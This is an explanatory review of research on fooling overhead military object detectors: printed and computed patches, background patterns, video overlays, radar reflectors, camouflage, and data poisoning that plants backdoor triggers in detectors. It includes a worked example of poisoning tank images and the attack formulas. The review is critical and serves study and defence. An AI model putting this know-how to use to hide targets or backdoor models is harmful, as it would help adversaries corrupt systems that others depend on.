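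Oddly, dropping the penalty weakened the pattern even on screen, where nothing had to be printed. Fine speckle probably disappears when the software shrinks the pattern to fit the photograph. Each pattern pixel represented 8 millimetres of ground, so in images at 15 centimetres per pixel, the resolution of the detector's training set, one image pixel would blend about 19 pattern pixels in each direction.

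Lowering objectness can only hide a target. To make the model give a chosen wrong label, the adversary would need an objective that rewards that label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) says that a targeted version can be derived in a similar way, but its own method was designed to hide aircraft. A computed pattern could in principle give the adversary the most control over the error, but it also requires the most knowledge, because the adversary needs either the model itself or a substitute similar enough for the pattern to transfer.

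### Cars with patterns on the roof and on the ground

Du and colleagues, a team at two Australian universities, describe their work as one of the first demonstrations of physical attacks in aerial scenes. Earlier researchers had pasted patterns into overhead images without printing them. Du's team attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector, after fine-tuning it on Mundhenk and colleagues' Cars Overhead With Context dataset. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

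They tested a rectangle on the car's roof and three strips on the ground, arranged like the letter Π so that a car could drive in through the open side. The ground strips manipulate the scene and leave the car unaltered, but they protect it only while it is parked there. The team photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

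On screen, they measured the average objectness reduction, the fall in each car's score as a share of its original score. A fall from 0.90 to 0.18, for example, is an 80 percent reduction. On the side street, the computed strips lowered objectness by 81 percent and the roof pattern by 71 percent. Random colours in the same positions lowered it by 22 and 29 percent, respectively.

For the printed patterns they needed another measure, because nobody can film the same moment with and without a pattern. They divided a car's average score in the frames with the pattern by its average score in the frames without it. A lower ratio means a stronger attack, and a ratio of 0.25 means a quarter of the score remained. In these tests the roof pattern lowered the score more than the strips did.

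Woo and Lee examined this reversal in May 2026. They used the same kind of detector and the same street scene, and added a third placement with one strip on each side of the car. The table gives their results for patterns computed without simulated weather. The detector's mAP was 56.2 percent on images without a pattern.

| | Roof | Three strips around the car | Two strips beside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
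| Objectness reduction on screen, computed pattern | 72.6% | 85.5% | 67.4% |
| Objectness reduction on screen, random pattern | 29.1% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| mAP on screen, computed pattern | 6.0% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| mAP on screen, random pattern | 20.0% | 27.3% | 39.7% |
| Share of score remaining, printed pattern on the street | 0.20 to 0.34 | 0.43 and 0.75 | not tested |

The on-screen results are close to those from 2021, and the printed results are the same ones. Woo and Lee's table cites Du and colleagues and matches theirs row for row, and the numbers of video frames also agree. The physical evidence for the reversal therefore comes from one experiment reported in two papers.

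### Why the order reversed in print

The direct comparison between the printed patterns covers only two cars, parked in sunlight on one street. On average, the roof pattern reduced the grey car's objectness score to 0.251 times its value without the pattern, and the white car's to 0.285 times. With the ground strips, the figures were 0.429 and 0.748. If both cars started at an objectness of 0.9, the roof pattern would bring them down to about 0.23 and 0.26, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss both. The strips would bring the grey car down to 0.39 and the white car only to 0.67, so the detector would still report the white one. The score in any single frame could be higher or lower than these averages.

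Woo and Lee attribute the difference to how each pattern relates to the car. On screen, the software puts the strips in exactly the right place, at the right size and in full view. On a real street, the viewpoint shifts, objects can cover part of a strip, and small placement errors change the distance between the strip and the car. A roof pattern moves with the car because it is attached to it.

This fits the figures. The roof pattern left about 27 to 29 percent of the score on screen and about 25 to 29 percent in the matching printed tests, so it worked almost as well in print. The strips left 15 to 19 percent on screen but 43 and 75 percent in print. The comparison is rough because the on-screen and printed measures average the scores differently, but the strips' weaker effect in print needs explaining.

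The strips' shape may also have contributed. They were 20 centimetres wide, little more than one pixel at the resolution of the detector's training images. The roof pattern would have covered about 8 pixels by 6. A slight blur could mix most of a strip with the tarmac around it while leaving the middle of the roof pattern intact. Neither team moved or widened the printed strips to find out which explanation is right.

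The reversal also depends on the measure. By mAP, where a lower score means a stronger attack, the roof pattern was already slightly stronger than the strips on screen, at 6.0 percent against 7.5. Woo and Lee's conclusion that training with simulated rain, fog and snow doesn't help depends on the measure too. Patterns trained that way reduced objectness less, but they produced a lower mAP in all three placements.

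The location made as much difference as the pattern's placement. The ratios Woo and Lee cite in support of the roof pattern, 0.197 to 0.343, come only from the street. In the car park, the roof pattern left the grey car with 0.509 of its score and the white car with 0.746, as much as the white car kept with ground strips on the street. Woo and Lee had computed a separate roof pattern for the car park and filmed there from 20 metres higher, and either change could have affected the scores.

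### How much comes from the pattern being there

The random patterns show the effect of placing a colourful object on or near a car without optimising it. Random strips around the car cut mAP from 56.2 to 27.3 percent, about 59 percent of the fall that the computed strips caused. The random pattern accounted for 72 percent of the fall on the roof and 37 percent with the two side strips. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the computed patterns. Their objectness figures support this, but the mAP figures suggest that much of the damage comes from the mere presence of an extra object.

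This is also the closest these experiments come to testing added objects. Meaningless coloured strips on the ground made the detector considerably worse, even though they never touched the car. But such strips don't usually appear near cars, so the result doesn't show that an adversary could exploit a learned association. The fall in mAP also doesn't measure how many cars the strips caused the detector to miss.

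Without a random control, an experimenter could credit the computed pattern with an effect that any decal would have. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared every computed roof decal with a random one of the same size. The mere presence of a decal accounted for most of the apparent success against detectors. After they subtracted the control's effect, the attack success rate was no more than 2.6 percentage points on any of the four detectors.

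### Model aircraft on printed backgrounds

A group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an reported much stronger results with patterns that surround the whole target. Their 2022 method could place a patch beside an aircraft instead of on it. They had observed that patterns worked better when they were larger and closer to the target, so in 2023 they extended the pattern right up to the aircraft's outline. They photographed a model aircraft, extracted its silhouette and used a computer to alter everything else in a square around it.

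Lian and colleagues also minimised the average objectness score of all detected aircraft instead of the highest score, so every detected aircraft influenced each adjustment of the pattern. They kept the smoothness penalty but left out the one for unprintable colours.

They then placed 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale on the printed patterns and photographed them. The table gives the average confidence for four detectors. In the black-box tests, the team computed the pattern on one version of YOLOv5 and used it against the others.

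| Detector | No pattern | Pattern computed on the same detector | Pattern computed on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.904 | 0.000 | – |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.264 | 0.128 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.034 |

The team ignored every detection scoring below 0.2, so a value of 0.000 doesn't mean the detector's score was zero. The pattern computed on YOLOv5 worked better against Faster R-CNN than the one computed on Faster R-CNN itself, so an adversary may not need access to the target model to make an effective pattern. Full knowledge of a model evidently doesn't guarantee the strongest pattern, because the search can stop at a good solution and miss a better one.

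However, how well a pattern works on other detectors depends on the substitute used to compute it. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to 20 detectors in a longer paper, *CBA*. A pattern computed on YOLOv2, an older detector, hid the aircraft completely from YOLOv2 but had almost no effect on the versions of YOLOv5. Four of those versions kept an average confidence of 0.82 to 0.89, about the same as without a pattern. The team suggests that a weak detector contains too little information to guide a pattern that works on stronger ones.

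In the longer paper, the team also put patterns from their 2022 method in the same places and at the same size as the new ones. These patterns barely changed the detections, so it is unlikely that covering the ground was enough to hide the aircraft. A plain or random sheet would have been a better control, since the older patterns were designed for a different placement.

The new patterns were far less effective on screen. The researchers pasted them beside real aircraft in aerial photographs and measured average precision against what the detector had found in the unaltered images, which counted as 100 percent. Across ten detectors, average precision stayed between 29 and 75 percent even when the pattern had been computed on the detector being tested. With the cars, by contrast, the ground strips had done better on screen than off it. Placement probably explains much of why the aircraft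 patterns did worse on screen. On the table, each aircraft stood inside its pattern, which replaced all the ground nearby, while in the aerial photographs the pattern lay to one side and the original ground remained.

The table-top test leaves out much of what makes a full-sized attack difficult. At 1:400, a pattern 10 centimetres wide represents one 40 metres wide on an airfield. The team reports that the aircraft stayed hidden under varied lighting and camera angles, but it tested this only at model scale. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 method that balances a background pattern's strength against its area, which would address part of the size problem.

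Another obstacle is that the attacker may not know which detector the enemy uses. *Attack Anything* (2024) replaces an object's background with a computed pattern and can optimise that pattern against several detectors at once. An attacker could therefore avoid relying on a single substitute for the enemy's detector, although the real one might still differ from all of those used.

### Newer kinds of model

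YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and an army might now use a transformer instead. Older image networks mostly combine information from neighbouring pixels, layer by layer. A transformer can compare distant parts of an image directly, so distant background might influence it more, though the tests by Lian and colleagues don't settle this. Swin Transformer was generally the hardest of their ten detectors to mislead on screen, yet it missed nearly all the model aircraft when they stood on the printed patterns. Its resistance seems to depend on where the pattern is placed and on the kind of image.

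In 2026, Shrestha and colleagues tested both transformers and older networks, but they used decals on vehicle roofs instead of changed backgrounds. Most of their tests used simulated drone images, and several of the models performed segmentation, labelling every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Heat maps suggested that the decals weakened the evidence for a vehicle in the area they covered, rather than drawing the model's attention. These results can't be carried over to backgrounds, because a pattern on the ground covers no part of the vehicle and would have to work differently.

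In the physical test, the printed decals had no detectable effect. The test showed only that their success rate was probably no higher than 13.3 percent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the result doesn't rule out that the decals worked as well in print as on screen.

One of the segmentation models tested, CLIPSeg, takes the name of the object from a written prompt. This makes it a simple vision-language model, a model that connects images with text. The tests with CLIPSeg do not show how such a model would respond to a missing road or an added trailer, but they do suggest that the adversary would also have to guess the prompt. The user can look for a "truck" one day and a "military vehicle" the next without retraining the model, and a change that hides the target under one description may not hide it under another.

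## Do these manipulations work at real distances and on real sensors?

Du and colleagues' printed patterns worked on cars seen from 40 to 60 metres up, and Lian and colleagues' worked on model aircraft on a table. Military drones and satellites often take images from kilometres away, at angles the adversary cannot choose. RAND, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, tried to find out how much of the laboratory threat remains under these conditions.

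In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined a force searching for an opponent's most valuable equipment with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. They assumed the opponent had to change things on the ground, because anyone who had broken into the force's computers could do more damage than altering pixels would. They studied only attempts to hide equipment, and concluded that these pose less risk than academic research implies and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective.

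### What secrecy about the model is worth

The team first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 32-by-32-pixel images of ten kinds of object, such as ships, dogs and trucks. The classifier labelled 73 percent of test images correctly. They then changed every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the loss. An attacker without the model's parameters had to train a substitute and use it to compute the changes.

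| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing would score 10 percent, so the classifier was close to useless in all five cases. The best-informed attacker lowered its accuracy by 65 percentage points, and complete secrecy reduced that loss by only 10 points. Zhang and colleagues still advise armies to protect their parameters and training data, though they concede in an endnote that knowing these gave the attacker only a minor advantage here.

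Tests on CIFAR-10 may understate the value of secrecy because its images are much alike, which the team suspects made the substitute model very similar to the target. When they blurred the substitute's training images to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 percent. An army's attack would probably lose more effectiveness than that if the army had never seen an image from its enemy's satellite. The attacker in this test could also edit every pixel in the image file, which nobody can do from the ground.

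### A Jeep in the desert

For the field test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert while a drone followed and filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The main patches were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. The detectors were all versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, and the attacker knew everything about them. The team had fine-tuned one on satellite photographs from the public xView collection, one on Mundhenk and colleagues' aerial photographs of cars, and one on drone photographs of a Humvee in the desert.

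Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues first tested the patches on screen. Their technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), gives each detector's mean average precision (mAP) on images like those it was trained on. The small patch measured 160 pixels a side and the large one 320.

| | Satellite images | Aerial images of cars | Drone images of a Humvee |
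|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 5% | 45% | 71% |
| Small patch, random colours | 4% | 40% | 71% |
| Small patch, computed | 0% | 19% | 14% |
| Large patch, random colours | 3% | 27% | 71% |
| Large patch, computed | 2% | 0% | 2% |

With the large patch, the Humvee detector's average recall fell only from 77 to 73 percent, so it still drew a box round most of the Humvees. Recall here includes boxes with low scores, so an operator's threshold might have removed some of the correct ones. The detector's mAP collapsed because it also drew many false boxes on and around the patch. Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as detection rates falling to nearly zero, which is misleading for this detector. The satellite detector's score could not fall far because it was only 5 percent before any attack, compared with 28 percent for the winner of the xView competition.

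The patches did far less outdoors. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches disturbed the detectors' bounding boxes when the drone was low. At 100 feet, for example, a detector marked the Jeep as two objects. The effect disappeared above about 100 feet. Hartnett and colleagues, however, found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, either by hiding the Jeep or by causing false detections on the patch itself.

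The two accounts may differ only in what they count as an effect. Marking one Jeep as two objects is an error, but the analyst still sees two boxes on the screen. Neither publication gives success rates by altitude, and Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evaluations were qualitative.

### Why distance defeated the patches

The patches still worked after printing. Photographed close up with a phone, they caused many false detections, while a photograph of a blank wall caused none. Digital patches also worked when the team added them to the desert footage. But when the team used a phone to photograph the Jeep with several printed patches attached, the patches caused no false detections. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the reason, and perhaps lighting.

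Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents 48 metres of ground, about the width of an American football field. The team printed it 1.2 metres wide, roughly 40 times smaller. In the example they show, shrinking a patch on screen to 89.5 percent of its intended size cancelled its effect. They computed one patch with random changes of size, from half to double, but saw no noticeable improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a patch for use at realistic distances would have to be at least as large as a football field, which rules out moving vehicles.

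The 100-foot limit is specific to these patches and this drone, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, which varies with the lens as well as the distance. If the drone had an 84-degree field of view, which is common on small models, its 1,920-pixel-wide video would have shown the patch about 43 pixels wide from 100 feet and 11 from 400. To show it 160 pixels wide, the drone would have had to hover about 8 metres above it. A surveillance aircraft with a long lens could see the same patch in more detail from much farther away, but the adversary would have to guess which lens it carried.

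Du and colleagues' printed patterns, whose results Woo and Lee later reused, lowered a detector's scores from farther away than RAND's limit of about 30 metres. Du's team had computed the patterns on photographs of the same street and car park where they tested them, randomly varying the size and lighting. RAND's team used images of other places and, with one exception, left out the random variation. An attacker who knows the site and the likely camera height may therefore do better than RAND's team did. Even so, Shrestha and colleagues cite a study by den Hollander and others in which patches on vehicles became less effective as the camera moved away.

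### A pattern that does not shrink

An attacker who can alter the video itself avoids this problem. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO laid a faint pattern over the whole camera image. It changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which an untrained viewer would not notice. They had full knowledge of the detector, a YOLOv3 model.

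Their videos show nine vehicles, seven of them military, filmed from the side at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Each vehicle drives in a circle, so the camera records it from every direction. The team computed a pattern from daytime infrared video at 1,500 metres and applied it at the seven other distances. Average mAP fell from 55 to 7 percent. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, and a shuffled version of the pattern lowered mAP by 16 percent.

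The relative fall in the detector's score ranged from 78 percent at 2,500 metres to 100 percent at 4,500 metres, where the detector scored only 10 percent even without an attack. The abstract reports a median fall above 95 percent, but the median of the figures for the separate distances is 90 percent.

The team also computed patterns from two vehicles and tested them on the other seven. On average, mAP fell by 97 percent in daytime infrared, 87 percent in night-time infrared and 75 percent in visible light. Patterns made for one sensor worked poorly on another. The daytime infrared pattern lowered mAP by 39 percent on night-time infrared and 29 percent on visible light, and the visible-light pattern lowered mAP by no more than 7 percent on either kind of infrared. Each sensor had its own detector, so the change of detector may explain some of the weaker results across sensors.

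These results are compatible with the Jeep test. A printed patch shrinks in the image along with the vehicle as it drives away, but the overlay stays the same size because software adds it after the camera captures the image. The TNO study shows that changes in a target's size and direction do not stop an attacker who can write to the video feed.

RAND and TNO disagree more about access. Van Lier and colleagues at TNO consider an attack that relies on access unlikely but serious, and suggest that an attacker might get in through a supplier, a software update or a maintenance visit. Hartnett and colleagues at RAND object that an intruder could use that access in more useful ways. They allow one exception, where an attacker alters images that one service has collected and is sending to another for analysis. An agency that buys images or analysis from outside firms, as NGA does, may have handovers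 of this kind.

### One sighting every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even an excellent patch would fail on a moving vehicle. If it fooled the detector in 99 percent of frames, they calculate, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for software to track it. The arithmetic is:

- chance of detection in each frame: 1 − 0.99 = 0.01
- average number of frames per detection: 1 / 0.01 = 100
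- time taken by 100 frames at 30 frames a second: 100 / 30 = 3.3 seconds

An endnote adds the assumption that errors are uncorrelated, meaning that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. This is doubtful, because a truck moving at 16 kilometres an hour travels only 15 centimetres between frames. The light and viewing angle barely change, so a patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

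Other researchers treat such images as related. Van Lier and colleagues trained their detector on only every fifteenth frame, because neighbouring frames contained nothing new. Shrestha and colleagues resample whole vehicles instead of single images when they calculate their margins of error, because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent.

To see how much the assumption matters, suppose each outcome lasts for a fixed stretch of video, and each new stretch has an independent 1 percent chance of detection.

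| Length of each stretch | Average time between sightings | Chance of a sighting within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | almost 100% |
| Half a second | 50 seconds | 70% |
| One second | 100 seconds | 45% |
| Ten seconds | about 17 minutes | 6% |

In every row, the detector finds the vehicle in 1 percent of frames, but as the stretches get longer, those frames are grouped into fewer, longer runs. In the last row, the truck could drive more than 4 kilometres between sightings, which would make it hard for software to join them into one track.

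How long a vehicle stays hidden depends on how quickly the view of it changes. A truck weaving between trees keeps giving the detector new chances to spot it, while one parked under a hovering drone might stay hidden throughout. If a patch fools the detector in 99 percent of images, a satellite that takes one picture a day would need 100 days on average to detect the vehicle. RAND's 3.3 seconds is therefore the shortest average wait for detection with such a patch. The 99 percent was a generous assumption, since no printed patch in the Jeep test came close to it.

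### Reflectors on radar

A printed pattern has little effect on radar, so Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles to produce bright spots in the image. They trained a detector to find and identify MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar images, then added the reflectors by computer.

| | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
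| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Random placement probably failed because most reflectors landed far from any vehicle. The result does not rule out an effect from reflectors deliberately placed beside one. On a few images, the team tried every possible position for three reflectors and found that they had the strongest effect when close together near a single vehicle.

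Retraining removed nearly all the damage, so the tactic would stop working once the defender noticed it and updated the model. However, the detector was retrained and tested on the same arrangement of reflectors, and it might perform less well against another. Nobody tested real reflectors under a real radar.

Zhang and colleagues also object that bright spots attract attention and might lead the defender to send a camera for a closer look. That makes reflectors a poor way to hide a launcher, but an army that uses decoys wants them to be noticed.

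The team concludes that recognition software adds no weakness to radar that an opponent could exploit in the field. Transmitters that feed false signals to the sensor can create or hide objects, but they would also mislead human analysts. Shaya later measured a weakness that this reasoning leaves out. Networks lost most of their accuracy on new terrain, without any reflector or transmitter.

### Paint and bodywork that somebody could make

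A crew must also be able to apply a pattern to a vehicle and still drive it. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, examined this constraint in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*. They covered computer-generated vehicles with computed patterns, then restricted the patterns' detail, colours and coverage. They also tried changing the vehicle's shape.

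They counted the vehicles each change hid, subtracted any it newly revealed, and divided by the number detected before the change. They computed the patterns with a simple image generator and retested them with a more realistic one.

| Change to the vehicle | Success, simple images | Success, realistic images |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pattern | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Pattern in blocks of about 15 cm | 94.8% | 63.8% |
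| Unrestricted pattern, windows left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Blocks in five set colours, windows left clear | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in set colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| Changed shape, ordinary paint | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Changed shape, blocks in five set colours | 89.3% | 77.9% |

The team rated each change by its cost, how hard it would be to install and how much it would hinder driving. Blocks in a few colours with clear windows were rated the most practical, because a crew could make them from stickers. The team concludes that more practical changes tend to be less effective.

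In the realistic images, leaving the windows clear reduced the attack's success rate by about 26 percentage points, but also limiting the pattern's detail and colours did not reduce it further. Even the sticker pattern hid 45 percent of vehicles, while a random pattern hid 20 percent, so computing the pattern added perhaps 24 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because the random pattern also covered the windows.

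Changing the shape worked best and would be the hardest to do. The chosen design let the bodywork bulge up to 40 percent of the vehicle's width, or about 70 centimetres on a car 1.8 metres wide. Adding a pattern reduced that to 20 percent, still about 36 centimetres. Nobody painted or rebuilt an actual vehicle. All these figures come from detectors trained on artificial images, and those detectors reached only 49 to 64 percent average precision on real photographs.

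Vehicles painted with adversarial camouflage may be harder to detect from above. In simulations for *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), unpainted parts such as tyres helped the detector at low angles, while views from higher up showed mostly painted surface. The steep angle itself accounts for some of the difficulty, because the same detector's average precision on an ordinary vehicle also fell, from 97.6 percent at ground level to 45.3 percent at an elevation of 60 degrees.

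*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts patterns to a fixed set of colours, much as ordinary camouflage does. The paper expressly does not claim that the patterns would hide anyone in the field.

### Objections to RAND's verdict

RAND's field evidence comes from one vehicle, one site and one method of computing patches. The detector design dates from 2015, and each version took no more than eight hours to train. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge these limits and accept that other attacks might work. They suspect the patches would have failed even with far greater resources, but call this conjecture. They also expect many real users to rely on lightly adapted models like theirs. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks, and suspect those successes were cherry-picked.

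Shrestha and colleagues' physical test with die-cast model vehicles supports the same conclusion, since printed decals had no detectable effect. Their upper limit of 13.3 percent on the success rate is what 21 failures in a row would give at 95 percent confidence. A limit below 1 percent would have required 299 failures in a row.

Poor colour reproduction may not be the main obstacle. Shrestha and colleagues computed a patch using only the colours their printer could produce, which they measured as 46 percent less vivid than those available on screen. In simulation, this patch was stronger against three of the six conventional segmentation models and weaker against two of the four detectors.

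*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim that these manipulations work in real conditions. It reports strong and stable results against several detectors when a drone filmed a person wearing a printed pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers. In digital tests, a pattern computed on Faster R-CNN hid 93 percent of figures from that detector and 66 percent from the newer YOLOv8. Without varied sizes during training, the 93 percent fell to 59, so preparing for different scales may help more than Hartnett and colleagues found. However, the simulated camera was only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, far from a satellite's view.

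Results for uncrewed boats fall in between. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a hull pattern limited to printable colours and designed with full knowledge of the target model. The pattern hid 6 of 33 boats from a small detector and 8 of 35 from a larger one. With so few images, the true rate for the small detector could be from about 9 to 34 percent. Severe glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, though glare and spray may hide boats even without the pattern. The pattern never made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless.

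RAND's study covers little about decoys because Zhang and colleagues lacked the time and resources and their sponsor preferred to leave them out. Hartnett and colleagues looked for false detections outdoors and found none that the patches had caused, although the same patches produced many on screen and in close-up photographs. A decoy could be useful even if it rarely worked, because on RAND's assumptions a pattern that caused a false detection in just 1 percent of frames would raise 1,080 false alarms an hour. The defender could set the software to ignore anything that appears in a single frame, but that would also discard the brief sightings that, in RAND's analysis, expose a patched vehicle.

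The Jeep test did not cover manipulating a scene with ordinary surroundings, such as an orchard or a row of trailers, either. These are much larger than a roof patch and stay visible at resolutions that blur a printed pattern away, so distance gives less protection to a model that relies on surroundings. Zhang and colleagues did find that unfamiliar conditions can cause errors without any patch. The detector trained on satellite images often labelled the Jeep a building, perhaps because the drone was so close, but it still drew a box round it in most frames.

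## How do misleading elements in training images corrupt a model?

The shortcuts in the radar experiments arose by accident from where each vehicle was parked. An adversary who can alter training images can create shortcuts deliberately by adding an element to some of the images and pairing it with the answer they want the model to give. The model then learns during ordinary training to rely on that element.

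### Constant errors and errors on cue

Some poisoning only makes a model worse. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes earlier work by Shen and colleagues on a shared model trained on data from many users. An attacker who poisoned 10 percent of the training data could make the model misclassify a chosen class 99 percent of the time. Gu and colleagues expect a developer to catch this, because the model would also fail on that class in testing.

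A backdoored model can pass a test on clean images because they lack the trigger, the element that sets off the error. It may also pass if some test images come from the poisoned collection, because its wrong answers will match those images' false labels.

Most published attacks alter both the image and its label. Clean-label poisoning leaves the label correct, so a reviewer who compares labels with images finds no mismatch.

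### Three hundred marked tanks

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 images of tanks. An intruder pastes a small orange marker onto 300 of them and changes their labels to "truck". No other image contains the marker, so the marker perfectly predicts the label "truck" in this collection.

A model that ignores the marker can't distinguish the 300 tanks from the other 700. The best it can do is give every tank a 70 percent probability of being a tank and 30 percent of being a truck, for an average loss of 0.61 per image. A model that uses the marker can bring the loss close to zero. Training therefore favours the marker for the same reason it favoured the road in the earlier example.

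The false labels can also cause errors without the marker. For a model that ignores the marker, 30 percent of the tanks in its training data are still labelled as trucks. If it gave every tank exactly a 30 percent probability of being a truck, it would still classify them all correctly, because "tank" would get 70 percent. But a network's estimates vary from image to image, so it will probably rate "truck" as more likely for some unmarked tanks. With 400 false labels, the split narrows to 60 against 40, and the network will probably misclassify more of them.

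A poisoned model can call a marked tank a truck because of the marker or because of the false labels. An experimenter who tests only marked tanks can't tell which caused the error.

### The formulas

Researchers usually add the trigger by blending it into the image:

x′ = α ⊙ t + (1 − α) ⊙ x

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger and x′ is the poisoned image. The opacity α runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 everywhere outside the trigger. If a clean pixel has a brightness of 100 and the trigger pixel has a brightness of 250, the poisoned pixel has a brightness of 220 at an opacity of 0.8 and 115 at an opacity of 0.1.

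The poisoning rate is r = |D′| / |D|, where |D′| is the number of altered images and |D| is the number of images in the training set. If the developer of the tank detector also has 2,000 images of trucks and cars, the rate is 300/3,000, or 10 percent, although the intruder has altered 30 percent of the tank images.

The attack success rate is ASR = k/n, where k is the number of successes in n attempts with the trigger present. It does not isolate the trigger's effect. Suppose the model misclassifies 40 of 100 tanks as trucks when they carry the trigger, and 35 of the same tanks when they don't. The attack success rate is 40 percent, but the trigger added only 5 percentage points.

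### From digits to road signs

Gu and colleagues established the usual form of the method. To the training set of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, they added copies of some images with one bright pixel in the corner, and they raised each copy's label by one, so that a marked 3 was labeled 4. The trained network gave the intended wrong answer for more than 99 percent of marked digits. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48 percent, compared with 0.50 percent for an unpoisoned network. Some filters in its first layer responded specifically to the bright pixel.

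They then poisoned a Faster R-CNN detector for American road signs, trained on 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and stop signs bearing a trigger were labeled as speed-limit signs. The three poisoned detectors misidentified 90 to 94 percent of stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent without poisoning. With the bomb as trigger, however, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, so a developer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

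The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. The test used only one sign, but it showed that a trigger added to training images by software could later work as a physical object. Unlike a computed patch, the trigger did not need a special pattern, because the model had learned during training to associate it with the wrong label.

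Part of the backdoor also survived when the team retrained the final layers of a poisoned American network on Swedish signs. The new network got 74.9 percent of clean signs right and 61.6 percent of marked ones. A network built from an unpoisoned American one got 70.2 percent of marked signs right, so the backdoor lowered accuracy on marked signs by about 9 points. Gu and colleagues cut that accuracy to 45.1 percent by amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger, but an attacker would need control of the model's parameters as well as its data to do this.

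### More ways for a detector to fail

A classifier can only give the wrong label. A detector can also miss an object, invent one or put the box in the wrong place. The label for a training image is a list of boxes and names, and the adversary edits the list according to the error it wants:

- To hide marked tanks, it deletes their boxes. Training treats whatever lies outside the boxes as background, so the detector learns that a marked tank is background.
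- To create false tanks, it adds a box labelled "tank" around each trigger on empty ground.
- To rename tanks, it keeps the boxes and changes the names.
- To displace detections, it changes the boxes' coordinates.

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) tested the first three of these, including two versions of renaming: a regional one, in which each trigger changes the name of the object it sits on, and a global one, in which one trigger in the corner changes the name of every object in the image. The tests used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on two collections of everyday photographs, VOC2007 and the much larger COCO, with a larger version of VOC2007 for the hiding attack. The trigger was a small chessboard, and the target class was "person".

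Chan and colleagues also took the detectors poisoned on COCO and fine-tuned them on clean VOC images, much as an army might adapt a downloaded model. The ranges in the table cover both detectors.

| Error | Poisoning rate | Success rate | Success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| Marked object renamed "person" | 30% | 59–88% | 18% |
| All objects renamed "person" | 30% | 47–76% | 14–15% |
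| Marked person missed | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

Making the detector report a person who wasn't there was easiest because it only had to recognise the trigger. To hide a person, it had to learn that the trigger overrides the person's appearance. Fine-tuning did little against either attack, but it removed most of the renaming. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because the two collections define some classes differently, so the features tied to the old names no longer matched.

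The trigger hid people from clean detectors less than 5 percent of the time, so its effect did not come merely from covering part of them. Pictures of everyday objects worked about as well as the chessboard, so an adversary could choose a trigger that looks natural in the scene.

The highest figure for global renaming, 75.7 percent for YOLOv3 on VOC2007, may be a mistake. The same number appears for regional renaming, although according to the text the global attack always did worse.

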